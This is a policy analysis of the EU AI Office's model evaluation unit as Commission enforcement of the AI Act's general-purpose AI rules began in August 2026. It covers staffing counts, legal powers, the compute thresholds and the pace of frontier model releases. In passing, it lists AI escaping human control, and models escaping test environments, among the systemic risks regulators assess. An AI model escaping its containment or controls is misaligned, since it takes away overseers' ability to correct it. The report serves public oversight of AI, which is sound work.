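# The EU AI Office's model evaluation unit and its capacity when enforcement began in August 2026

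## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the office that enforces them

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. National authorities largely enforce the rules for these. A shorter part, Chapter V, covers the large models on which many such products run. Only the European Commission enforces this part, through its AI Office. The office's AI safety unit assesses the most advanced models. According to press reports, the unit had 36 people in the week the Commission's enforcement powers began, on 2 August 2026.

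### Which models the rules cover

The Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model is a component that becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the legal text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows the Act, gives the definition of a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model). Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, names OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition has no numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training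 took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

A smaller group of GPAI models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale, affecting public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission gives examples including cyberattacks, incidents with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical material, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

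Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, a model enters this group if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In practice, classification depends mostly on the Act's presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the guideline figure for an ordinary GPAI model. The provider of such a model (the company that develops it and places it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the Future of Life Institute, that period starts when the provider meets the threshold or learns that it will, so a notification can arrive well before the model is on sale.

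The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, warned that the threshold was quickly going out of date because smaller models were becoming more capable. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. It can also designate a model below it as subject to the stricter duties, but the provider can contest the decision. Novelli and colleagues expected some providers to go to court, as Amazon and the retailer Zalando did over their classification under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They saw this right to contest both as a proper check on the Commission and as a way for rich companies to delay the stricter duties.

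### What providers must do

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* gives every GPAI provider four duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, ready for the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
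- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. The provider does nearly all of this work itself, and the AI Office checks whether it was done properly. Checking can be difficult because two competent engineers might interpret "state of the art" and "adequate" differently.

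These duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, either as a standalone model or inside one of its products, wherever the company has its headquarters. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before release, so how far the rules apply to a laboratory's internal testing is open to argument.

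### The timetable

The Act's duties for GPAI providers applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the new powers. So even after August 2026, the Commission first has to establish when a model reached the market.

| Date | What starts to apply |
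|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in listed areas, such as employment |
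| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates are new. Lawmakers had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules in August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were behind schedule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules a few days before they were due to apply. It did not change the GPAI timetable, so the Commission had to begin serious enforcement of the rules for model providers well before national authorities faced most of their own work.

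### The AI Office and the case for central enforcement

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the Act passed. Under the *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024), the office is not an independent agency but part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's digital department, and follows that department's annual management plan. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission, which is the body that imposes fines or orders models off the market.

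The office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Four of the units deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life sciences. The other two enforce the GPAI rules. The regulation and compliance unit is the legal team. When the Commission announced the structure in May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland described this unit's role as contributing to investigations and sanctions (*EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The AI safety unit provides the technical judgement on advanced models and their systemic risks. A case against a large provider needs both units, because a finding about a model's behaviour must hold up as evidence in a legal procedure. The office's total staff is therefore a poor measure of its enforcement capacity, since much of the office exists to promote AI.

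A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build on a model can also complain about its provider, and the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

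*Article 88* (activeMind.legal) gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over Chapter V. The aim is to avoid having 27 national authorities examine the same model, perhaps with different conclusions, when it is used in products across the EU. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly, partly because they lacked resources. National enforcement of the AI Act has had a similar start. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found only eight of 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026.

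Because enforcement is centralised, national regulators cannot take over a case under these rules if the AI Office lacks the staff to pursue a provider. They can only ask the Commission to act. Novelli and colleagues favoured a mixed design, with a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies at arm's length. They thought this design was the most likely to be robust because it would balance the strengths and weaknesses of a purely central design and a purely agency-based one. The EU chose to keep the function inside the Commission. Since the Omnibus, the office also supervises AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

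### Powers and fines

The Commission's formal powers run from questions to fines:

- **Information.** Under Article 91 the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It first used this power in August 2026.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 the AI Office can test a model itself, under certain conditions, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through an API (an interface for querying the model by program) or other technical means, including source code.
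- **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
- **Fines.** Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach.

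The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaks the substantive rules, ignores a corrective measure, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. For Alphabet, Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. If there were one, a provider with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to withhold information.

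Under Article 93, the Commission can require measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". This bears directly on the AI safety unit, because the Commission cannot order mitigation unless it can carry out or commission a convincing evaluation. The power to restrict or withdraw a model does not carry the same express condition, but the Commission would still have to show that such a drastic step was necessary and appropriate. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

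The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they fall short. The dialogues had been running for a year before August 2026. They probably take fewer people than a formal case, but nothing said in them binds a provider until the Commission turns it into a decision.

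### The Code of Practice

Much of that dialogue concerns the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers, while the one on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. Providers that sign the code can show compliance with the Act by following it. The Omnibus confirms that signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, though the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and, Christoph notes, can expect more requests for information.

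Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. No Chinese company was on that first list. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the code because it considered it too restrictive.

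These refusals matter in practice for a small unit because a common code lets its staff check many companies against one set of commitments. Staff have to assess separately whatever alternative Meta proposes, and they can use the code to check xAI on safety but not on copyright or transparency.

### What regulatory capacity means

Regulatory capacity is a regulator's ability to find breaches, prove them and correct them. It depends on staff, skills, money, legal powers, political backing, and access to documents and company staff as well as to the model. Strength in one of these can only partly make up for weakness in another. A large staff of lawyers cannot test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and skilled testers can do little if the provider has not given them access to the version in question. Money pays for computing time and outside contractors, which can make up for some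 missing staff, but someone inside the office still has to judge the contractors' work.

Recital 29 of the Omnibus comes close to this definition. It calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate human, financial and technical resources for its enforcement work "within reasonable timeframes", including enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But the recital gives no figure and does not change the EU's budget procedure. The 2024 decision was more modest and drew the office's officials from DG CONNECT's existing or redeployed staff.

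Political backing is the hardest of the six components to measure. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its experts can build a case but cannot decide alone to bring it. The Commission also wants AI companies to invest in Europe. Of the six, only the legal powers were fully in place on 2 August 2026.

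## How many people work in the AI safety unit

The AI safety unit had about 38 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. A Commission official gave that number on 30 July 2026, and it is the best sourced of several that appeared that summer. The better-known figure is 36, but the difference hardly affects what the unit can do. The safety unit shares enforcement with a legal unit, and counting both roughly doubles the headcount.

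### The published counts

The figure of 36 comes from *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, published by The Next Web on 28 July 2026. The headline gives 36 as the size of the unit "wielding" the new powers, but the article itself gives it only as the number of people in the unit that evaluates cutting-edge models. The Next Web gives no source for the number, so it could have come from the Commission or another news report, and it could have been weeks old.

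Most of the other counts have a clearer origin. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP), asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered, and *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported her reply by early June. On 30 July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave figures from an unnamed Commission official and a lower one from Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had just helped to organise a letter urging the Commission to use its powers.

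Two days later, the Cypriot outlet Politis carried a news agency report, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which gave a combined total for the two enforcement units. The latest count is from a New York Times article of 27 September, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
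| By early June | Over 40 | AI safety unit | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| By early June | More than 140 | Whole AI Office | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July | 36 | AI safety unit | The Next Web, unattributed |
| 30 July | 38 | AI safety unit | Commission official, in Soares |
| 30 July | 34 | Regulation and compliance unit | Commission official, in Soares |
| 30 July | 145 | Whole AI Office | Commission official, in Soares |
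| 30 July | About 35 | People who "work on enforcement" | Touzet, in Soares |
| 1 August | 71 | Both enforcement units | Politis |
| 27 September | About 40 | AI safety unit | New York Times, in Uuk |

The Commission separately proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, which happens to match the safety unit's headcount. Those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the EU "is now expanding" the office by 38 people.

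### Why the counts differ

The figures of 36 and 38 are only two days apart. Two people could have joined in that time, which is more likely if The Next Web used an older number.

The two sources may also have counted different kinds of staff. The Commission employs permanent officials, temporary staff and contract staff, and it also hosts seconded national experts, who are on loan from member states' administrations. The AI Office has at least one such expert. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of Luca Massarelli describes him as a technology specialist on secondment at the office, with experience in national cyber defence. A count of everyone working at the office would include him, but a count of the Commission's own employees would not. Part-time work could also make the counts differ, because two half-time employees are two people but only one full-time post. None of the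 sources gives its counting method.

The combined figure of 71 is one less than 72, the sum of the Commission official's numbers. Both may date from the same day, since the agency report cites a Commission official who spoke to journalists on Thursday 30 July. One person joining or leaving would explain the difference, as would a mistake. The total also does not show whether the safety unit had 36 or 38 people, because if the legal unit had 34, the safety unit would have had 37.

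Virkkunen's "over 40" is harder to reconcile with 38, because it means at least 41 and rounding can't explain the gap, which remains unexplained. If she and the official counted in the same way, the safety unit lost at least three people in the weeks before enforcement began. That is possible in a unit of this size, but the office's total headcount shows no matching fall. She may instead have included secondees, trainees or recruits who had not yet started. She also had some reason to count generously, because Müller was asking whether the EU could enforce its own law.

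The New York Times figure of about 40 fits nearly all of this. It could be 38 rounded up or 41 rounded down, so it is not evidence that the unit grew during its first two months of enforcement.

Of these figures, 38 is the best supported. It is exact, and a Commission official gave it together with figures for the legal unit and the whole office, which makes a mix-up between them less likely. But it comes from one unnamed official, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to the low forties.

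### Whether 36 people wield the powers

The Next Web's headline is misleading about who enforces the rules. The regulation and compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, according to the French law firm Soulier Avocats, so its lawyers are closer to "wielding" the power to fine than the safety unit is. A fairer headline would have said that about 72 people work in the two units and that the Commission takes the final decisions.

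However, 72 is too high a count of the people who work on cases against model providers. The regulation and compliance unit also has to help member states apply the whole AI Act consistently, including the parts that national authorities enforce. The European Commission lists the office's tasks under the Act as including writing guidelines and secondary legislation, drawing up codes of practice, and developing benchmarks for model capabilities. Some of this work helps enforcement indirectly, since a good benchmark is useful in every later evaluation, but it leaves staff less time for cases.

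Touzet's "about 35" may be an estimate of the staff left after subtracting this other work. It may equally be the size of one of the two units, since both are within a few people of that figure. She did not define it in her remarks to Soares, where she argued that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. There is no published breakdown of staff time to check it against. The number of people enforcing the GPAI rules is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, a much wider margin than the dispute over 36 and 38.

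The safety unit's headcount is still the right starting point for the narrower question of how many people could assess whether a provider tested its model properly. The legal unit can establish that a provider missed a deadline or failed to hand over a document, but it would need the safety unit to establish that a test, such as one for dangerous cyber capabilities, was too weak.

### Growth since 2024

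The first staffing plan was smaller than the office is today. In February 2024 Kroet reported from official minutes that the office would need about 100 people, 20 from within the Commission and 80 from elsewhere. By May the plan had grown to more than 140. The Law Society of Ireland understood that the office would have that many when it began work on 16 June 2024, while Soulier Avocats wrote, more accurately, that it would "ultimately" have them.

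Six months after it started, the office was well short of its staffing target. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted around 85 staff, with only around 30 of them working specifically on implementing the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German MEP who followed the AI Act negotiations for his political group, was arguing for a far larger office, so he had an interest in a low number. He also complained that the EU had promised 80 additional people for the Act in December 2023, but the new staff seemed to be spread across the whole office, including its work on international coordination and AI for societal good.

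The office then grew fairly steadily. It had more than 100 experts a year after its launch, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff by the autumn of 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160, but at the end of July 2026, seven months after that deadline, it had 145. The Commission's web page on the office still listed "more than 125" after May 2026, at about the time Virkkunen told Parliament it had more than 140.

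Between Voss's count and the official figures of July 2026, the office grew by about 60 people, or roughly 70%. Most of the new staff seem to have gone to enforcement. If Voss's 30 people correspond to today's two enforcement units, those units gained about 42 staff and grew from around a third of the office to half. The comparison is rough, because Voss counted people by task and the Commission official counted them by unit. Some staff in the two units may have had other tasks in 2024, and some people elsewhere in the office may have worked on the Act. Even so, the shift is large enough that it probably reflects a real change of priorities, and it partly addresses Voss's complaint about how staff were allocated.

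The safety unit is harder to trace separately because Voss did not distinguish its staff from the lawyers. The counts from June to September 2026 show no clear rise. On the available figures, the unit was about the same size when enforcement began as it had reached by the spring.

### Skills and leadership

According to Virkkunen's reply, most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". She gave no percentage, and in a unit of 38, a majority could be as few as 20 people. A technical background could also include both a researcher who has trained large models and an engineer who has spent a career securing networks. Only some of these people will have designed or run an evaluation of an advanced model.

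Expertise in cybersecurity is useful for assessing the risk of cyberattacks. It also helps somewhat with loss of control, since a model that escapes a test environment has to get through its security. It helps much less in judging whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen. Virkkunen's answer, as Pisonero Hernández quoted it, mentions no field other than cybersecurity, so it is unclear how much expertise the unit has in biology or in the study of persuasion. The unit can get some outside help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports DG CONNECT and whose staff are not included in any of the counts above. But that help is also in cybersecurity.

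Transformer reported that the unit's first member of staff was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Two other early recruits were Simon Möller, previously at Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the AI Office as a whole in two rounds in 2024, but Transformer did not specify how many went to the safety unit.

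The office has also lost staff, and it struggles to compete in the labour market. At least two of its members moved to the British institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. In a unit of around 38, one or two departures could remove most of the expertise in a particular risk while barely changing the headcount.

For its first year and a half the unit had no permanent head. In June 2024 Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report by the news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache would take the job. Tudorache had been one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act and had pressed for a European AI office during the talks. He evidently never took the post. On 19 December 2025 Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse would fill the post, which had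 been vacant since the office started work.

The vacancy therefore covered the drafting of the Code of Practice and the first months in which providers had duties under the Act. The unit evidently kept working, but it probably had less influence within DG CONNECT, because a permanent head is usually the person who argues for a unit's staff and priorities. Bertuzzi reported Delescluse's appointment a little over seven months before enforcement began. Delescluse's two decades of experience in digital policy should help him steer a difficult case through the Commission, but technical judgement falls largely to the specialists who work under him and to the office's lead scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant at the time of Bertuzzi's report.

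## The companies and models the unit oversees

More than 30 companies fall under the rules for general-purpose AI. By mid-2025, about a dozen developers worldwide had trained a model large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. The AI safety unit has 38 staff, or between one and eight per company, depending on which companies are counted.

### Providers and models

The Commission wrote to more than 30 GPAI providers in August 2026, and there may be others it did not write to. By September, 21 companies had signed the whole Code of Practice. Even if all 21 received a letter, at least ten recipients had not signed in full, so staff cannot check those companies against all of the Code's commitments.

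The number of models is larger and less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found 81 models by 2024 whose training took more than 10^23 operations, the Commission's guideline figure for an ordinary GPAI model, up from 11 in 2020. More than half of the known models came from the United States and a quarter from China. Some of the 81 only process images or were never on sale in the EU, so the figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the number of regulated models.

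Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published one yet. The AI Office presumably knows how many such models there are, because it receives the providers' notifications, but outsiders have to rely on estimates.

In the most careful estimate, Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it could not rule out that another 22 did too. More than half of the 33 come from three companies: OpenAI developed eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu AI have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each. Only Mistral, of the 12 developers, is based in the EU, which supports The Next Web's remark that the Act will "overwhelmingly police non-European companies".

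The list stops at mid-2025, however, so it includes neither GPT-5 nor any model from 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, put the number of models above the EU threshold at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Steady growth from 33 models in mid-2025 to that range would mean roughly 55 to 85 by the end of 2026. This is a rough interpolation between two sources, and some of the older models are no longer in use, but the true number is probably well above 33.

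### The compute threshold in practice

A provider can estimate the compute used to train a typical language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that the model learns) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text in its training data), then multiplying the result by about six. The six comes from the roughly two operations per token that each parameter takes part in when the model makes a prediction, plus four more when the training process corrects it. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

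Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on more than its size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. If training used all of them for every token, the model would cross the threshold after about 600 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Meta used for Llama. But many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. If Kimi K3 activated 50 billion, a number chosen only for illustration, it would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

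Outsiders rarely have the numbers they need for this calculation. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the score of the developer's model.

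When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to misclassify a model near the threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

For some developers, the errors may also run mainly in one direction. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He is in a position to know the figures, although Anthropic has not published them for each model. The same day, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in a post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that most Claude models released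 in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. The total covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong post by backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms, which means a given amount of computing now produces a more capable model. Anyone who infers compute from test scores would therefore overestimate how much an efficient developer used. Epoch AI recognised this problem with Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and declined to estimate the model's compute from its scores.

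The disclosure has less immediate effect in the EU than in the United States. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, pointed out that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so several Claude models are probably well below the American threshold but above the European one. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that American lawmakers lower their threshold to 10^25. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

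The same trend could eventually undermine the EU's threshold too. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. If efficiency keeps improving, some very capable models will eventually fall below 10^25. The Commission could still designate them as carrying systemic risk, but the AI safety unit would have to gather much of the evidence model by model. At present, the unit can rely on providers' own compute calculations in most cases, which saves its small staff a great deal of work.

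### The pace of releases

The table covers a year of Anthropic's models and gives an idea of how quickly models change. It draws on figures in 机器之心. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

| Month in 2026 | Model released | Score | Score of unreleased internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release) | not given | none listed |
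| June | Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | none listed |
| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 |
| Between September and November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 (November) |

From Mythos Preview in April to Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic released a leading model at least every seven weeks or so, not counting smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. If five leading providers kept up this pace, the AI safety unit would receive a new frontier model at least every ten days or so. An assessment that took several months would probably end after the provider had replaced the model.

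That sum treats every release as a new model, which may overstate the work. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and Fable 5.1 was only slightly better. The three may well share most of their initial training. If so, a provider could argue that they are versions of one model. Epoch AI likewise does not count variants of a model separately.

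However, a shared origin is weak reassurance about safety. Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5 despite the similar loss. Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Most of that gain must have come from later training, which can also change how a model behaves. The unit could reuse some of what it knew about an earlier version, but it could not assume that the old test results still held.

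The last column of the table shows that in both August and September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher than anything it had released. By November, its best internal model was almost seven points ahead of Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than its best public one. If the Act's duties mostly begin when a model reaches the market, the AI safety unit will often examine models weaker than those their developers already use.

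### The size of the companies

The companies also have far more money than the office that supervises them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. According to the analysis, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

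Revenue has grown quickly too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Christoph gives a turnover of more than €300 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A provider on this scale could easily put more lawyers and engineers on one request for information than the AI Office has in both enforcement units, and it can afford to go to court. But the Act leaves most of the testing to providers, and a rich company has fewer excuses for doing it badly. If its tests are thorough and it reports them honestly, the AI safety unit has much less to do. The unit's main problem is a provider that submits extensive documentation but leaves out or plays down an important result.

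The size of these companies also affects how much they could be fined. Three per cent of $65 billion is almost $2 billion, but the Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, so the maximum for a company growing as fast as Anthropic will be lower than its current revenue suggests.

### Staff per provider

The table divides the number of staff in the AI safety unit (38), and then in both enforcement units together (72), by several possible measures of workload. Both staff figures come from the Commission official.

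| What one divides by | Number | Safety unit (38 staff) | Both units (72 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI providers that received a letter | 30 | 1.3 each | 2.4 each |
| Developers on Epoch AI's list | 12 | 3.2 each | 6.0 each |
| Leading providers | 5 | 7.6 each | 14.4 each |
| Models on Epoch AI's list | 33 | 1.2 each | 2.2 each |

The figures in the first and last rows are probably too high, because the Commission wrote to more than 30 providers and Epoch AI's list is over a year old. Using the combined total of 71 from Politis makes almost no difference. The count of five leading providers is an unofficial judgement that would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two others, such as Meta and xAI.

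The row for leading providers is the most useful for the AI safety unit because most of the 30 companies do not make frontier models, and the legal unit can check much of their copyright and transparency work without technical testing. Even so, 7.6 people per company is a generous figure. It would be accurate only if every member of the unit, including its head and any administrative staff, worked full-time on those five companies and nobody wrote guidelines or benchmarks.

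Staff also have to cover several kinds of risk. The Next Web lists four from the Commission's guidance: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Dividing 38 people across five providers and four risks leaves 1.9 for each combination. In practice, a specialist in biological risk would probably look at all five companies' models, which is more efficient than having a separate team for each provider. But if two providers have problems with the same risk in the same month, both cases need the same few specialists, and colleagues with other skills can do little to help.

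Averages therefore overstate or understate the unit's capacity, depending on how many cases arrive at once. Thirty-eight people might cope with one serious investigation and routine contact with everyone else, but they would find three simultaneous investigations much harder. The ratios also leave out help from the Scientific Panel and outside contractors, and the unit's access to models, without which more staff would not achieve much.

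### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. These models used to trail well behind the best closed ones, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much closer. Moonshot billed it as the largest open-weight model at its launch, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and developers in a blind comparison of coding ability ranked it above both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, The Next Web reported. Cloutier and colleagues judged Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

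The Commission's strongest powers work poorly against open-weight models. If it orders the recall of a closed model, the provider can switch the model off on its own servers. The provider of an open-weight model can stop offering the download but has no control over existing copies, which companies that host models for others may still be running. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a fix in the provider's next version does not protect anyone from the previous one.

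For the same reason, an assessment of an open-weight model is far more useful before release than after it. The provider's notification may give the AI safety unit some warning, but the provider does not have to wait for the unit's opinion. The unit would have to notice a serious problem quickly, then either persuade the provider to delay or get the Commission to act before the weights were public.

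Open weights make testing easier, because staff can run the model without asking the provider for access, examine its internal workings and repeat a test as often as they like. The main obstacle to testing is hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would require more. The unit could rent this hardware, so the cost is a smaller problem than being unable to recall a model once its weights are public.

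### AI systems under the Omnibus

The Omnibus also put some AI systems under the AI Office's supervision on the day the Commission's powers over models began. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the office alone supervises AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. The office is also responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as the AI features in Google Search. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

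National authorities still oversee some systems in the first group, including those in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. They also oversee certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Even with these exceptions, the office now oversees many of the most widely used AI products in Europe.

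The new responsibility brings specific tasks:

- When a national authority gives good reasons to suspect a breach, the AI Office must reply within four months, stating whether it intends to act or why it will not.
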